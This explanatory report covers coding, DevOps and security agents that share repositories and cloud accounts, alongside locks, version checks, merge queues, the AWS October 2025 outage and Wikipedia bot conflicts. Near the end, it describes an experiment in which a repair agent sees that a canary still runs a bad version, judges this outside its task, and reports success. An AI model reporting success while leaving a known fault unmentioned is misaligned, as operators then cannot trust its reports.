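# Concurrent AI coding, DevOps and security agents on shared resources: deployment, coordination and risks

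## AI agents on shared repositories and cloud accounts

Companies use AI agents to write software, operate the systems it runs on, and find and fix its security weaknesses. These agents are language models that work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans its next step, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. A coding agent repairing a broken login page might search the project's files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its text into actions and the results back into text. Unlike a conventional script, which repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance, an agent can try another approach when one fails.

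An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. A session is one run of an agent on one task, with its own context (the text from which the model works) and its own permissions. The same product can run in dozens of sessions at once, and Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as a separate agent because each has its own context. A shared resource is anything that two or more agents can change, such as a file or a database. Agents that share a resource form a multi-agent system under the Gradient report's definition even if they never exchange messages, because the definition requires only that they can affect each other's actions or knowledge.

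### Repositories, pipelines and cloud accounts

A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Developers rarely edit the main version directly. They open a branch, which is a parallel line of changes, and then submit a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. People or programs can review the proposal. (GitLab, a service that hosts repositories, calls this a "merge request".) After the merge, an automated series of steps called a deployment pipeline builds the software, tests it and releases it to users.

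Much of this software runs on rented machines. A cloud account holds a customer's machines, databases, networks and permissions at a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Customers can change these resources through a web console, by typing commands, or with infrastructure as code, which consists of files that declare what cloud resources should exist. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool such as Terraform handles these files. The tool compares the declared state with its recorded state, makes a plan, and schedules the necessary calls to the provider's API, the set of commands that the provider offers to other programs. The files are usually kept in a repository, so merging a pull request can change a customer's network.

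A single customer of a cloud provider often consists of several parties. In an example from Li and colleagues, one team repairs the network while another adjusts computing capacity and a third configures security policies, each with only a partial view of the whole. The provider receives their operations as individual API calls, so it can see the state of the account but has no record of what each team was trying to achieve. Each team knows its own purpose but cannot tell whether another team's change has made that purpose unworkable. Human operators have handled this problem with agreed change windows, orchestrated workflows and manual recovery, and AI agents are now entering the same accounts as additional parties.

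### What the three kinds of agent read and change

AWS sells a coding agent, an operations agent and a security agent that can all work for the same customer. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (December 2025) introduced them together as Kiro autonomous agent, AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent, and described each as able to work for hours or days without constant intervention. A year later, AWS still offers all three, under partly different names and with wider powers.

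A coding agent reads a repository and a description of its task, then changes files on a branch and runs commands to test them. According to Seaman's *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent*, the agent became a mode of Kiro Web, a browser-based tool. In this mode it takes a task from planning through to a pull request, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment with configurable access). According to Kiro's documentation of October 2026, the product never merges changes automatically, so a person reviews the result before it reaches the main version. Kotak and Jia's *Agentic engineering in the cloud*, which announced the general release, describes single sessions that change several repositories at once, even where some are on GitHub and others on GitLab. It also describes scheduled runs that update dependencies or documentation with nobody present.

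A DevOps agent mainly reads evidence about running systems. If a firewall blocks traffic it should allow, AWS DevOps Agent reads the firewall's logs and policies, records of network traffic, route tables, and recent entries in CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) reports that the agent also connects to repositories and pipelines, so it can match a disruption to the deployment that caused it. An alarm can start an investigation automatically.

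When AWS made the agent generally available on 30 March 2026, it could investigate and recommend. AWS documented "directed actions", which include changes to the customer's own resources, on 25 August, according to its *Document history*. Three days later, in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) reported testing the agent on two demonstration faults. For the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule that let traffic reach a database. The agent drew up a repair plan but could not carry it out, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include the necessary operation. The second fault was in a route to the gateway that connects private machines to the internet. After Takayama approved its request, the agent created the route and the application recovered.

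An operator must approve each change separately, the credentials for it cover only the approved operation, and the agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator consents. However, Takayama found that the standard permission set, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows nearly everything outside identity and credential management and sets the upper limit on what an operator could approve. In December 2026 AWS introduced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, as generally available. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that the new agent reviews changes before they reach production and helps to resolve incidents.

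Of the three kinds of agent, security agents read the widest range of material. AWS Security Agent reads source code, design documents and infrastructure as code. It also runs penetration tests on the deployed application, simulating a break-in to find weaknesses an intruder could exploit. In June 2026, AWS announced that the agent would scan pull requests and deliver fix commits (saved sets of changes) into the customer's GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket workflow. The agent has since become part of a larger service, AWS Continuum, whose product page describes patches that go straight to developers and "fast, reversible mitigations" within limits that the customer sets. In the initial "learn mode", a person approves each action. The customer can later move to an "enforce mode", in which AWS says remediation becomes increasingly automatic for chosen categories of risk.

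It is less clear how much of this customers can use. Penetration testing was generally available by June 2026, while code review was still in preview. In December, El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA, la confianza* (2026) still described Continuum, presumably the newer service for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, as a preview limited to authorised customers in four regions.

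Together, the documented features let all three agents work on one pull request. Kiro opens it, the security agent adds a commit with a fix, and the DevOps agent, which gained the ability to review GitHub pull requests automatically in June 2026, assesses whether the change is ready for release. The DevOps and security agents can then change the cloud account where the merged code runs. A customer could combine similar agents from several vendors, but would have less reason to expect them to work well together.

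### How deployments differ

Two companies with identical products can differ greatly in how much they expose their agents to each other, depending largely on what the agents share. Developers commonly give each coding agent a separate working directory (the folder of files it edits), but this solves a narrower problem than it may seem to.

| What the agents share | What one agent can do to another | Effect of separate working directories |
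|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Overwrite or delete unfinished edits | Removes the problem |
| Repository | Merge a change that clashes with another branch | Postpones the clash until the merge |
| Deployment pipeline | Break a common test environment, or release first | None |
| Cloud account | Alter networks, machines and databases, or exhaust a quota | None |
| Credentials | Use up a request limit, or obscure who made a change | None |

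Suppose two agents each have a private copy of an online shop's code, but both copies contain the address of the same test database. One agent renames a column in the database to add a feature, and the other agent's tests begin to fail although no file in its directory has changed. The second agent may well start to "repair" code that was never broken. A company can also give each agent its own database, and AWS is previewing a feature for this, which MarketBeat describes as isolated versions of a production database where agents can test their changes. But someone has to set this up separately, and it covers only the database.

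Cloud resources are harder to separate, because resources with no visible connection can draw on the same limited supply. Li and colleagues mention the processor quota that a provider grants per region, the addresses available within a subnet (a subdivision of a network), and disks that accept only a fixed number of attached machines. Two agents can therefore interfere with each other even if each only creates its own machine. Some platforms divide infrastructure into separately managed units, each with its own files and owners. This clarifies who is responsible for what, but conflicts still arise between units through shared dependencies and capacity.

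The structure of large companies adds to the overlap. AWS advises that central teams running databases, networks and monitoring for many applications each set up their own Agent Space, which defines the accounts and tools AWS DevOps Agent can reach. An application team's agent and the database team's agent may then each stay within scope while the database team is changing a database the application depends on. A preview-period version of AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* states that all Agent Spaces in an account share the account's third-party tokens and keys, though AWS may have changed this since. If this still holds, an outside service receives requests from several agents under one credential.

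Deployments also differ in who gives the instructions. In some, a single planner splits a task among worker agents, as commercial coding tools already do according to Reid and colleagues. The planner can assign different files to different workers before any of them begins. In a company with several principals, no one has this role. A developer may ask for a new feature while an on-call engineer approves a route change and the security team schedules a scan with automatic fixes. Each instruction is reasonable, but no one has compared them. If the principals belong to different organisations, they have no common superior who could compare their instructions.

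Some newer products blur these distinctions. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) describes Shared Kiro Crew, a group of agents with common memory, skills and schedules that a whole team uses. ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano* (2026) reports that the crew has its own identity, permissions and budget, and that its pull requests appear under its own name. Several people can therefore instruct a group of agents that looks like a single contributor from the outside.

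Finally, a few products give agents information about one another. The monitoring company New Relic has linked its operations agents to AWS DevOps Agent so that they can investigate incidents together, according to its press release, *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (TMCnet, 2026). Since June 2026 the AWS agent has also been able to delegate parts of an investigation to remote agents that support Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. However, such a link covers only one kind of work. Two agents that use it to exchange findings about an outage do not learn through it that a coding session is rewriting the affected service.

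Agents with no channel between them notice each other only through side effects, such as a changed file or a failed API call. The error message seldom helps, because it shows that an operation was impossible but not that another session is pursuing an incompatible goal. The least protected arrangement is several principals sharing one cloud account with no channel between sessions, because nobody has divided the work beforehand and the agents have no one to ask.

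### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can impose rules on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and agree on a set of rules, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority and treat unfamiliar agents as untrusted by default.

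A typical company deployment of coding, DevOps and security agents belongs to the singular tier. The Gradient report puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's operations agent, in this tier. Agents bought from a vendor also belong to it, because the report treats the customer and vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But a deployment can leave the tier without the company noticing. The report warns about systems built for human customers or suppliers, some of whom now send agents instead. By the same reasoning, a public repository that accepts pull requests from strangers' agents is outside the singular tier, even if the company runs every other agent on it.

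A company in the singular tier has authority over all the agents, but it may not be coordinating them. It could stop any session, require common logs or make agents queue for a resource, yet it may have done none of this and may have no list of the sessions running in its main account. It can introduce the locks and reconciliation loops that conventional automation has long used, or some newer equivalent, without anyone else's agreement.

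### How common such deployments are

There appears to be no published count of organisations that run all three kinds of agent on the same repositories and accounts. The closest description comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had several agents but rarely connected them by design. Agents working for different principals could still encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or codebases. If this is right, contact between agents is usually unplanned. But the findings rest on conversations for which Reid and colleagues thank only ten people by name, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

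Katie Norton, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told TechTarget that security agents that find a weakness, fix it and verify the fix were "probably in the early adopter/early majority stage" across vendors. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, she names Google Cloud, GitHub, GitLab, Harness and Datadog among the companies with similar features. Her estimate is an informed judgement about the market, not a survey of users. A survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 76% of organisations had seen sharp growth in non-human identities, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). These identities include ordinary service accounts as well as agents, and the figure does not show how many of them can change the same resource.

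Vendors offer larger numbers with less evidence. AWS claims that millions of developers used Kiro in 2026 and that monthly users grew roughly ninefold in a year, according to ENTER.CO. New Relic states in a press release for its own product that 78% of leaders reported more incidents after deploying AI-generated code. These claims concern the popularity of one tool and the quality of generated code, so even if accurate, they don't show how often two sessions work on the same resource at the same time. Company repositories and cloud accounts are mostly closed to outside researchers, but anyone can check which agents had pull requests open at the same time in a public repository.

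## How conventional automation avoids collisions

Scripts, deployment tools and human administrators shared repositories and cloud accounts long before AI agents did, and engineers built mechanisms to stop them from undoing each other's work. Most of these mechanisms address some form of the lost update. Suppose a file lists the addresses that may connect to a database. Two programs read the file, each adds an address to its own copy, and each writes its whole copy back. The program that writes second erases the other's address, and neither receives an error.

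### Locks and leases

A lock prevents lost updates by giving one client (any program that requests access) the sole right to change a resource until it releases the lock. Terraform, for example, locks the state file in which it records the resources it manages. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, says in its *State Locking* documentation that the tool takes the lock automatically before any operation that could write to the state, and stops if it can't get the lock. This keeps two colleagues who run Terraform on the same configuration from corrupting the state by writing to it at the same time.

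Terraform's lock covers only one state file and works only among clients that request it, so it doesn't stop someone who edits the same network in the web console, or a second Terraform configuration that manages a neighbouring part of the account. Some storage systems that can hold the state don't support locking. Users can also turn locking off for most commands, although HashiCorp advises against this.

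If a crash destroys the machine running Terraform, the lock can remain in place. HashiCorp's *Recovering from State Disasters* recommends the `force-unlock` command for such cases, but warns users to be certain first what happened to the process. If it is still running, removing its lock allows another process to write at the same time. The command requires the lock's unique ID to prevent users from removing the wrong lock. According to HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command*, it does not modify infrastructure, so anything the crashed process left half built stays that way.

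A lease avoids the manual step because it expires unless its holder renews it. But a holder can lose its lease without detecting it. Kleppmann (2016), analysing locks that span several machines, describes a client that takes a lease on a file, reads the file, and then pauses for longer than the lease lasts. The cause might be garbage collection, which can halt a program while the system frees unused memory. The lease expires, and another client takes the lease and changes the file. The first client then resumes and overwrites the newer version with its outdated copy. HBase, a distributed database, once had this bug.

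The client could check its lease just before writing, but it may pause between the check and the write. Even if the client never pauses, the network can delay its write request until after the lease expires. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

His solution is a fencing token, a number that rises every time the lock service grants the lock. In his example, client 1 receives the number 33 and pauses. Client 2 then receives 34 and attaches it to its write. When client 1 later sends its write with the number 33, the storage server rejects it because it has already processed 34. This works even if clocks are inaccurate and client 1 doesn't notice the delay. Hazelcast, a data platform, issues such tokens with its locks, and the data store etcd includes a demonstration in which storage rejects a write from a resumed client because its lock version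 is out of date.

Fencing works only if the resource itself, such as a storage system or cloud API, checks the token. Kleppmann recommends tokens on every access under the lock, which would include reads. If reads carried no token, client 2 could read the file while holding token 34, and the server would still accept a late write from client 1 that arrived before client 2's first write. Client 2 would then overwrite a change it had not read.

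How much this matters depends on the purpose of the lock. If a lock only saves effort, two machines may repeat the same work and add a few cents to the bill when it fails, but the failure of a lock that protects correctness can corrupt data. Kleppmann drew this distinction to criticise Redlock, an algorithm that grants a lock when a majority of, say, five Redis databases agree. Suppose client 1 holds the lock on databases A, B and C. If the clock on C jumps forward, the lock on C expires early, and client 2 can form a majority from C, D and E. Both clients then act as if they alone hold the lock. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), published a reply, which Kleppmann conceded made some good points, though he stood by his conclusions.

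If a company put a single lock on its whole cloud account, changes would have to run one at a time. Li and colleagues reject this option because most cloud operations do not conflict, and their own design for cloud agents uses finer locks. Terraform runs independent operations in parallel. Finer locks allow more simultaneous work but can lead to deadlock, in which one client holds the lock on the network and waits for the lock on the database, while another client does the reverse. Engineers usually prevent this by making all clients take locks in the same order, which requires each client to know in advance which resources it will need.

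### Optimistic concurrency control

Locks add overhead even when nobody else wants the resource. Optimistic concurrency control instead lets every client proceed and checks for conflicts only when a client writes. The server keeps a version number for each object. A client that changes the object sends back the number it read, and the server rejects the write if the number has changed since.

Kubernetes, a system for running applications across a group of machines called a cluster, works this way. Each of its objects carries a resource version that changes with every write. In the example below, client A wants to raise the number of copies of an application from three to five, and client B wants to raise the memory of each copy from 1 GB to 2 GB. Both send back the complete object. (Real resource versions are longer than these.)

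| Step | Client A | Client B | Stored object afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads version 7 | Reads version 7 | Version 7: 3 copies, 1 GB |
| 2 | Sends 5 copies and 1 GB, based on version 7 | | Version 8: 5 copies, 1 GB |
| 3 | | Sends 3 copies and 2 GB, based on version 7 | Unchanged, and client B receives a conflict error |
| 4 | | Reads version 8 | Unchanged |
| 5 | | Sends 5 copies and 2 GB, based on version 8 | Version 9: 5 copies, 2 GB |

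If the server had accepted the write in step 3, client A's two extra copies would have disappeared. A client that crashes between reading and writing does no harm, because it holds nothing that others need. However, clients waste effort when many of them try to update the same object. If ten clients read the same version, write at the same time and keep retrying together, only one succeeds in each round, so they need 55 attempts to make ten changes.

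Other tools use the same principle. Git, the version control system behind GitHub and GitLab, rejects an ordinary push to a branch that has gained new commits since the developer last fetched it. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if the state has changed since it made the plan.

The version check covers only the object that the client writes, even if the decision to write depended on another object. An administrator's script might read a firewall rule, find that a port is closed to the internet, and therefore remove the password from a service behind it. If someone opens the port in the meantime, the service's version number stays the same, so the server accepts the script's change. A client can also send Kubernetes a partial change, known as a patch, without a version number.

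The outcome also depends on what a client does after a rejection. A careful client rereads the object and works out its change again. Resending the old data with the new version number defeats the check. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Server-Side Apply (SSA) in Kubernetes Operators* objects even to careful retries, arguing that they hide the underlying mistake of sending fields that the client doesn't own. In the table, for example, client B had no reason to send the number of copies.

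### Reconciliation loops and field ownership

Much of the automation in Kubernetes consists of reconciliation loops. A program called a controller compares the declared state with the actual state, acts to remove the difference, and starts again. A Deployment object, for example, declares how many copies, or replicas, of an application should run. If it declares three and a machine failure leaves two, the controller starts another. The controller needs no record of its earlier steps, so after a crash it can resume from the current state. But a loop treats every difference as an error, including one that someone made on purpose.

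LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) lists many programs that can write to a single Deployment, including command-line and deployment tools, autoscalers and several kinds of controller. Suppose that a deployment tool's file declares three replicas, but traffic rises and an autoscaler increases the number to eight because the processors are busy. The deployment tool then removes five replicas to match its file, while customers are using the application, and the autoscaler puts them back. Version checks cannot prevent this, because both programs read the latest version before they write and are following incompatible instructions.

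Strimzi, a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, describes such a loop (Strimzi, 2026). Another controller modified all resources, including those that Strimzi managed. Strimzi overwrote each change with its own declared state, which could cause an endless series of updates, along with warnings and errors. To solve this, the project added support for Server-Side Apply, a Kubernetes feature that assigns ownership of individual fields.

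Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how a server can detect conflicting changes. Each client sends only the fields it is setting, along with its name as a "field manager", and the server records which manager set which field. If another manager tries to apply a different value, the server rejects the request and reports a conflict. The second client can then force its value through and take over the field, drop the field from its file and leave it to the first manager, or adopt the existing value and share ownership.

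In the autoscaler example, the deployment tool first applies a file that sets the replica count to three, and becomes the owner of that field. When traffic rises, the autoscaler changes the count to eight with an ordinary update and becomes the new owner. The next time the tool applies its file, it receives a conflict error and the count stays at eight. Someone can then remove the replica count from the file.

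If the user deletes the line before the autoscaler has written to the field, the field has no owner and the server resets it to the default of one replica, so an application running three copies would drop to one. Kubernetes recommends leaving the line in place until the conflict appears. A user who doesn't want to wait can apply the value again under a temporary manager's name, so that this manager owns the field until the autoscaler takes over.

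Field ownership is easy to bypass. The autoscaler in the example took the field with an ordinary update, which never fails because of ownership. The documentation strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on the objects they own, since they may be unable to resolve the conflicts themselves. Two controllers that both follow this advice for the same field would still overwrite each other, though the record of owners would show an administrator which programs were involved.

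Ownership also depends on the names that clients supply. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, sends the name "kubectl" by default, whoever is using it. The server therefore treats two people who keep the default as one manager and raises no conflict between them. If a manager leaves out a field that it applied last time, the server removes that field unless another manager owns it. One person's file could thus delete settings that came from the other's.

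Finally, a client has to send exactly the values it intends. Kubernetes (2021) gives the example of a program that intends to set only an autoscaler's minimum number of replicas. Because the programming language Go fills in missing numbers with zero, the program also sends a maximum of zero, which instructs the autoscaler to shut down every copy. The server cannot distinguish this accident from a deliberate choice. It also doesn't check whether fields with different owners are compatible. For example, one manager can double an application's memory while another doubles its replicas, and the cluster may have room for either change but not both.

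### Branches, merges and merge queues

Developers who work on separate branches don't need locks while they edit. Git compares their changes later, when it combines the branches in a three-way merge. It finds the last version that both branches share and checks what each has changed since. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both made the same change, it keeps one copy. If they changed the same lines differently, Git reports a textual conflict and leaves the decision to the developer.

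Suppose the shared version of an online shop's code sets a time limit of 30 seconds. If one branch raises it to 60 and the other leaves it alone, the merged version uses 60. If the other branch had lowered it to 10, Git would report a conflict. But Git compares only text, so it can miss a semantic conflict, in which changes merge cleanly but don't work together. For example, one developer might rename a function from "price" to "net_price" and update every place that uses it, while another adds a new page that calls "price". Git merges the branches because they change different lines, but the new page calls a function that no longer exists.

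Most teams rely on automated tests to catch such errors. Hosting services such as GitHub let a team set checks that a pull request must pass before it can merge. In the example, both pull requests pass, because each branch works on its own. The team can also require every branch to include the latest version of the main branch before it merges. The second developer then has to update the branch and run the tests again, and this time they fail. But each merge now puts every other open pull request out of date, so if the checks take 20 minutes, the team can merge at most three pull requests an hour.

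A merge queue automates and speeds up this process. Suppose pull requests A, B and C enter the queue in that order. The queue builds three temporary versions: main with A, main with A and B, and main with all three. It can test them at the same time, and if they all pass, the three pull requests merge after 20 minutes instead of an hour. If the version with A and B fails, the queue removes B, rebuilds C's version without it, and tests again.

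The queue ensures that the code reaching the main branch has passed the required checks in the combination that merges. It can't detect a contradiction that no test covers, and it may remove a sound pull request because a test is unreliable. It also covers only the repository, so two changes can pass every test and still fail in production because someone has altered the network in the meantime.

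### Code owners, approvals and change windows

None of these mechanisms evaluates a client's reason for wanting a change, so organisations depend on people to do that. A code owners file assigns parts of a repository to particular people or teams. When a pull request changes their files, GitHub requests their review and can block the merge until an owner approves. An owner may remember that another team is about to replace the component, or that a strange-looking setting is there for a reason.

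Approvals become outdated when circumstances change. GitHub can cancel an approval when someone adds new commits to the pull request, but it has no comparable trigger for a change to the database that the code uses. If the database changes after the owner approves the proposal, the code may be merged without anyone reviewing it again.

Change windows limit risky work to agreed hours, when the people responsible are available and other teams hold back. During a change freeze, teams postpone all but urgent work. Such rules are crude, but they separate changes even when nobody has worked out how those changes might interact. They also assume that participants read the calendar, that the number of changes is small enough for people to discuss, and that someone can be reached when things go wrong. (Some tools for coding agents imitate part of this by having a session claim a task before starting.)

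Li and colleagues stress that the cloud interface does not enforce these conventions. If someone ignores or misunderstands one, the provider still carries out any operation that is technically valid. Tools that detect drift can copy an unexpected change back into the infrastructure files, but only after the files and the cloud account have diverged.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Even an organisation that designs all its own automation can get these mechanisms wrong. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a collision between two copies of the same program disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the system that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DNS translates names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines.

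The system has two parts. A DNS Planner regularly produces a plan for each of the service's endpoints, the names through which clients reach it. A plan lists the machines that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Three DNS Enactors, which run independently in separate locations so that one can fail without stopping the others, apply the plans. An Enactor makes each update as a transaction, so an endpoint never receives a mixture of two plans. The failure developed as follows:

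1. An Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one previously applied. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. The Enactor then met unusually long delays and had to retry its updates on several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to all endpoints.
4. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
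5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use. All addresses for the regional endpoint disappeared, and the system was left in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Like Kleppmann's paused client, the delayed Enactor acted on a check that had been correct when it was made but had since become stale. The transactions made each update atomic but did not ensure that updates were applied in the right order. Since the plans already had an order, the system could have compared the two plans inside every transaction and rejected the older one, much as a storage server rejects an old fencing token. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and has said only that it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

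The clean-up process had a separate flaw. It used a plan's age to determine that the plan was no longer in use, which was reliable as long as the Enactors ran at roughly normal speed. Checking which plan was active as part of the deletion would have prevented the loss of the addresses, even after the old plan had returned.

The endpoint failed at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the cause by 12:38 am and restored them by 2:25 am, but by then the outage had spread to other automation. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, holds leases on its physical servers and needs DynamoDB to renew them. These leases gradually expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

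When DynamoDB recovered, EC2's management system tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many servers that renewals timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 am they limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again. Meanwhile, customers had received "insufficient capacity" errors, although the physical machines were there. A person or agent who believed the message might have looked for capacity elsewhere.

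Another automated system then made the problem worse. New virtual machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks sometimes failed on working equipment. The automation removed these machines from service and returned them when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered further removals. At 9:36 am engineers disabled the automatic failover, which returned the healthy capacity to service. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 pm.

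This reconstruction relies on AWS's own account, which outsiders can't check against the internal logs. But the account is detailed, and it describes a design error rather than bad luck. One company wrote all the programs involved, gave them a common purpose and controlled every resource they touched.

### Reverts between Wikipedia bots

Different volunteers independently write and run Wikipedia's bots, which correct links, undo vandalism and do other routine editing. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2017) examined the edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. The researchers looked for reverts, in which one editor undoes another's contribution by restoring an earlier version of the article. They detected these by computing a fingerprint of the full text after every edit and searching for matches.

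On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, compared with an average of three for humans reverting each other. Portuguese Wikipedia had the highest average for bots, at 185, and German the lowest mentioned, at 24. Bots typically reverted each other about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Bots were also more likely than humans to revert each other in turn. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the disagreements arose because volunteers created bots without a formal way to coordinate with other owners.

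The averages make the conflict sound worse than it was, because bots make far more edits than people and a smaller proportion of their edits are reverts, as the study notes. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013 many editions began to get these links from Wikidata, a central database, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they had observed had since ended.

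Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, questioned whether most reverts between bots were conflict. In March 2013, for example, Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. It was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant. Addbot's operator had described the task in advance to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that reviews proposed bots, and received permission. He had also consulted other language editions and published a page showing where the bot would run.

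Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. About 562,000 were on encyclopedia articles, and in 93.9% of these the other bot never responded. Half of the article reverts undid edits more than 62 days old. They then read individual cases and used the bots' edit summaries to classify the rest. On English Wikipedia, about 49% of article reverts concerned links between languages, and 45% repaired redirects after a human renamed a page. If editors rename a page and later change the name back, the second repair restores the earlier text and counts as a revert, although both bots worked as intended.

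By their most cautious estimate, at most 4% of the reverts on articles were real conflicts. Further assumptions lower this to about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. The lower figure counts only repeated exchanges in which reverts followed within 180 days, so it leaves out cases where one bot wrongly overwrote another and the other never returned. It also relies on edit summaries, which describe what a bot's programmer intended and may not match what the bot did. Both researchers had long contributed to Wikipedia and had worked for the foundation that runs it, which helped them interpret the records but may also have made them more sympathetic to Wikipedia's bot policies. On balance, their case is convincing because they looked at what the bots were doing, whereas the earlier study inferred conflict from the pattern of edits. They also published their data and code.

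The conflicts that remain have quite different causes:

- **Incompatible formats.** Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened links of this kind wherever it found them. Mathbot updated its lists daily and FrescoBot ran every month or two, so they undid each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012. Their developers had no fundamental disagreement, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once somebody mentioned it.
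- **A software bug.** In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references but deleted part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on a single article. Throughout, CyberBot II's edit summaries claimed that it was "rescuing" sources.
- **An incomplete instruction.** After a discussion about the name of a category of video games, an administrator told Cydebot to move articles to the new name. The administrator forgot to update the page that RussBot followed, so RussBot moved them back.
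- **A dispute between people.** Mathbot also linked to redirects and disambiguation pages, which mathematics editors found useful but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged. Other bots kept changing these links. The owners and other editors settled the matter after two months and about 17,500 words of discussion.

Wikipedia had strong conventions for dealing with conflicts between bots. Bots needed approval for a specific task, their operators had to answer complaints, and any administrator could block a malfunctioning bot. Geiger and Halfaker found that the community had already noticed and resolved every conflict they examined. But each approval covers one bot's task, and two acceptable tasks can still be incompatible. People also noticed frequent collisions much sooner than infrequent ones. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II attracted several complaints within days, while Mathbot and FrescoBot, which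 collided only once every month or two, continued for two and a half years.

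## What changes when automation observes, infers and plans

The programmer of a conventional script decides beforehand which files it reads, which resources it changes and what it does after an error. This was true even of Wikipedia bots that collided, such as Mathbot and FrescoBot. An agent makes many of these decisions during the session, based on what it has read so far. Locks, version checks and reconciliation loops still work when an agent uses them, but they depend on assumptions about their clients that are often false for agents.

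### An open set of actions

A Kubernetes autoscaler changes the number of copies of an application and little else, so an engineer can list its possible conflicts in advance. An agent with a command line can do whatever its permissions allow. If its principal asks it to fix a slow checkout page, it might edit code, add a database index, enlarge a machine or change a network route, and the principal may not know which until the session ends.

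Taking locks in an agreed order prevents deadlock, but an agent can't do this if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs the network as well as the database. Dividing the work beforehand has the same weakness. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that removes an outdated argument from Django, a web framework. The plan gave each agent its own packages, but two of them had to edit the same test file. One of the two also relied on an attribute that another agent had already deleted.

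It is also hard to record what an agent has read or changed. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shell command does not declare what it will read or write, and that one change to a cluster can trigger others through the cluster's own controllers. The paper also reports that *S-Bus* (2026), which reconstructs each agent's reads from its web traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in a coding workload.

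### Plans built on old readings

When an agent reads a file, the text stays in its context unchanged. If somebody then edits the file, the model keeps working from the old text until the agent rereads it or receives notice of the change. A Kubernetes controller largely avoids this problem because it checks the state afresh on every pass. Kleppmann's paused client also acted on outdated information, but it had only one reading to check. An agent may have made fifty readings, and its plan doesn't list which ones it depends on.

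Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty release had left several services running a bad version, and one agent had to find and repair them all. A second agent had to prepare a canary, a copy of one service that would later receive a small share of the traffic. The repair agent listed the affected services before the canary existed. The second agent read the service's version and built the canary from it about two seconds before the repair agent fixed the original. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version. The repair agent saw this in a closing check but judged it outside its task. Because the two agents never wrote to the same object, a version check on each write would not have caught the error.

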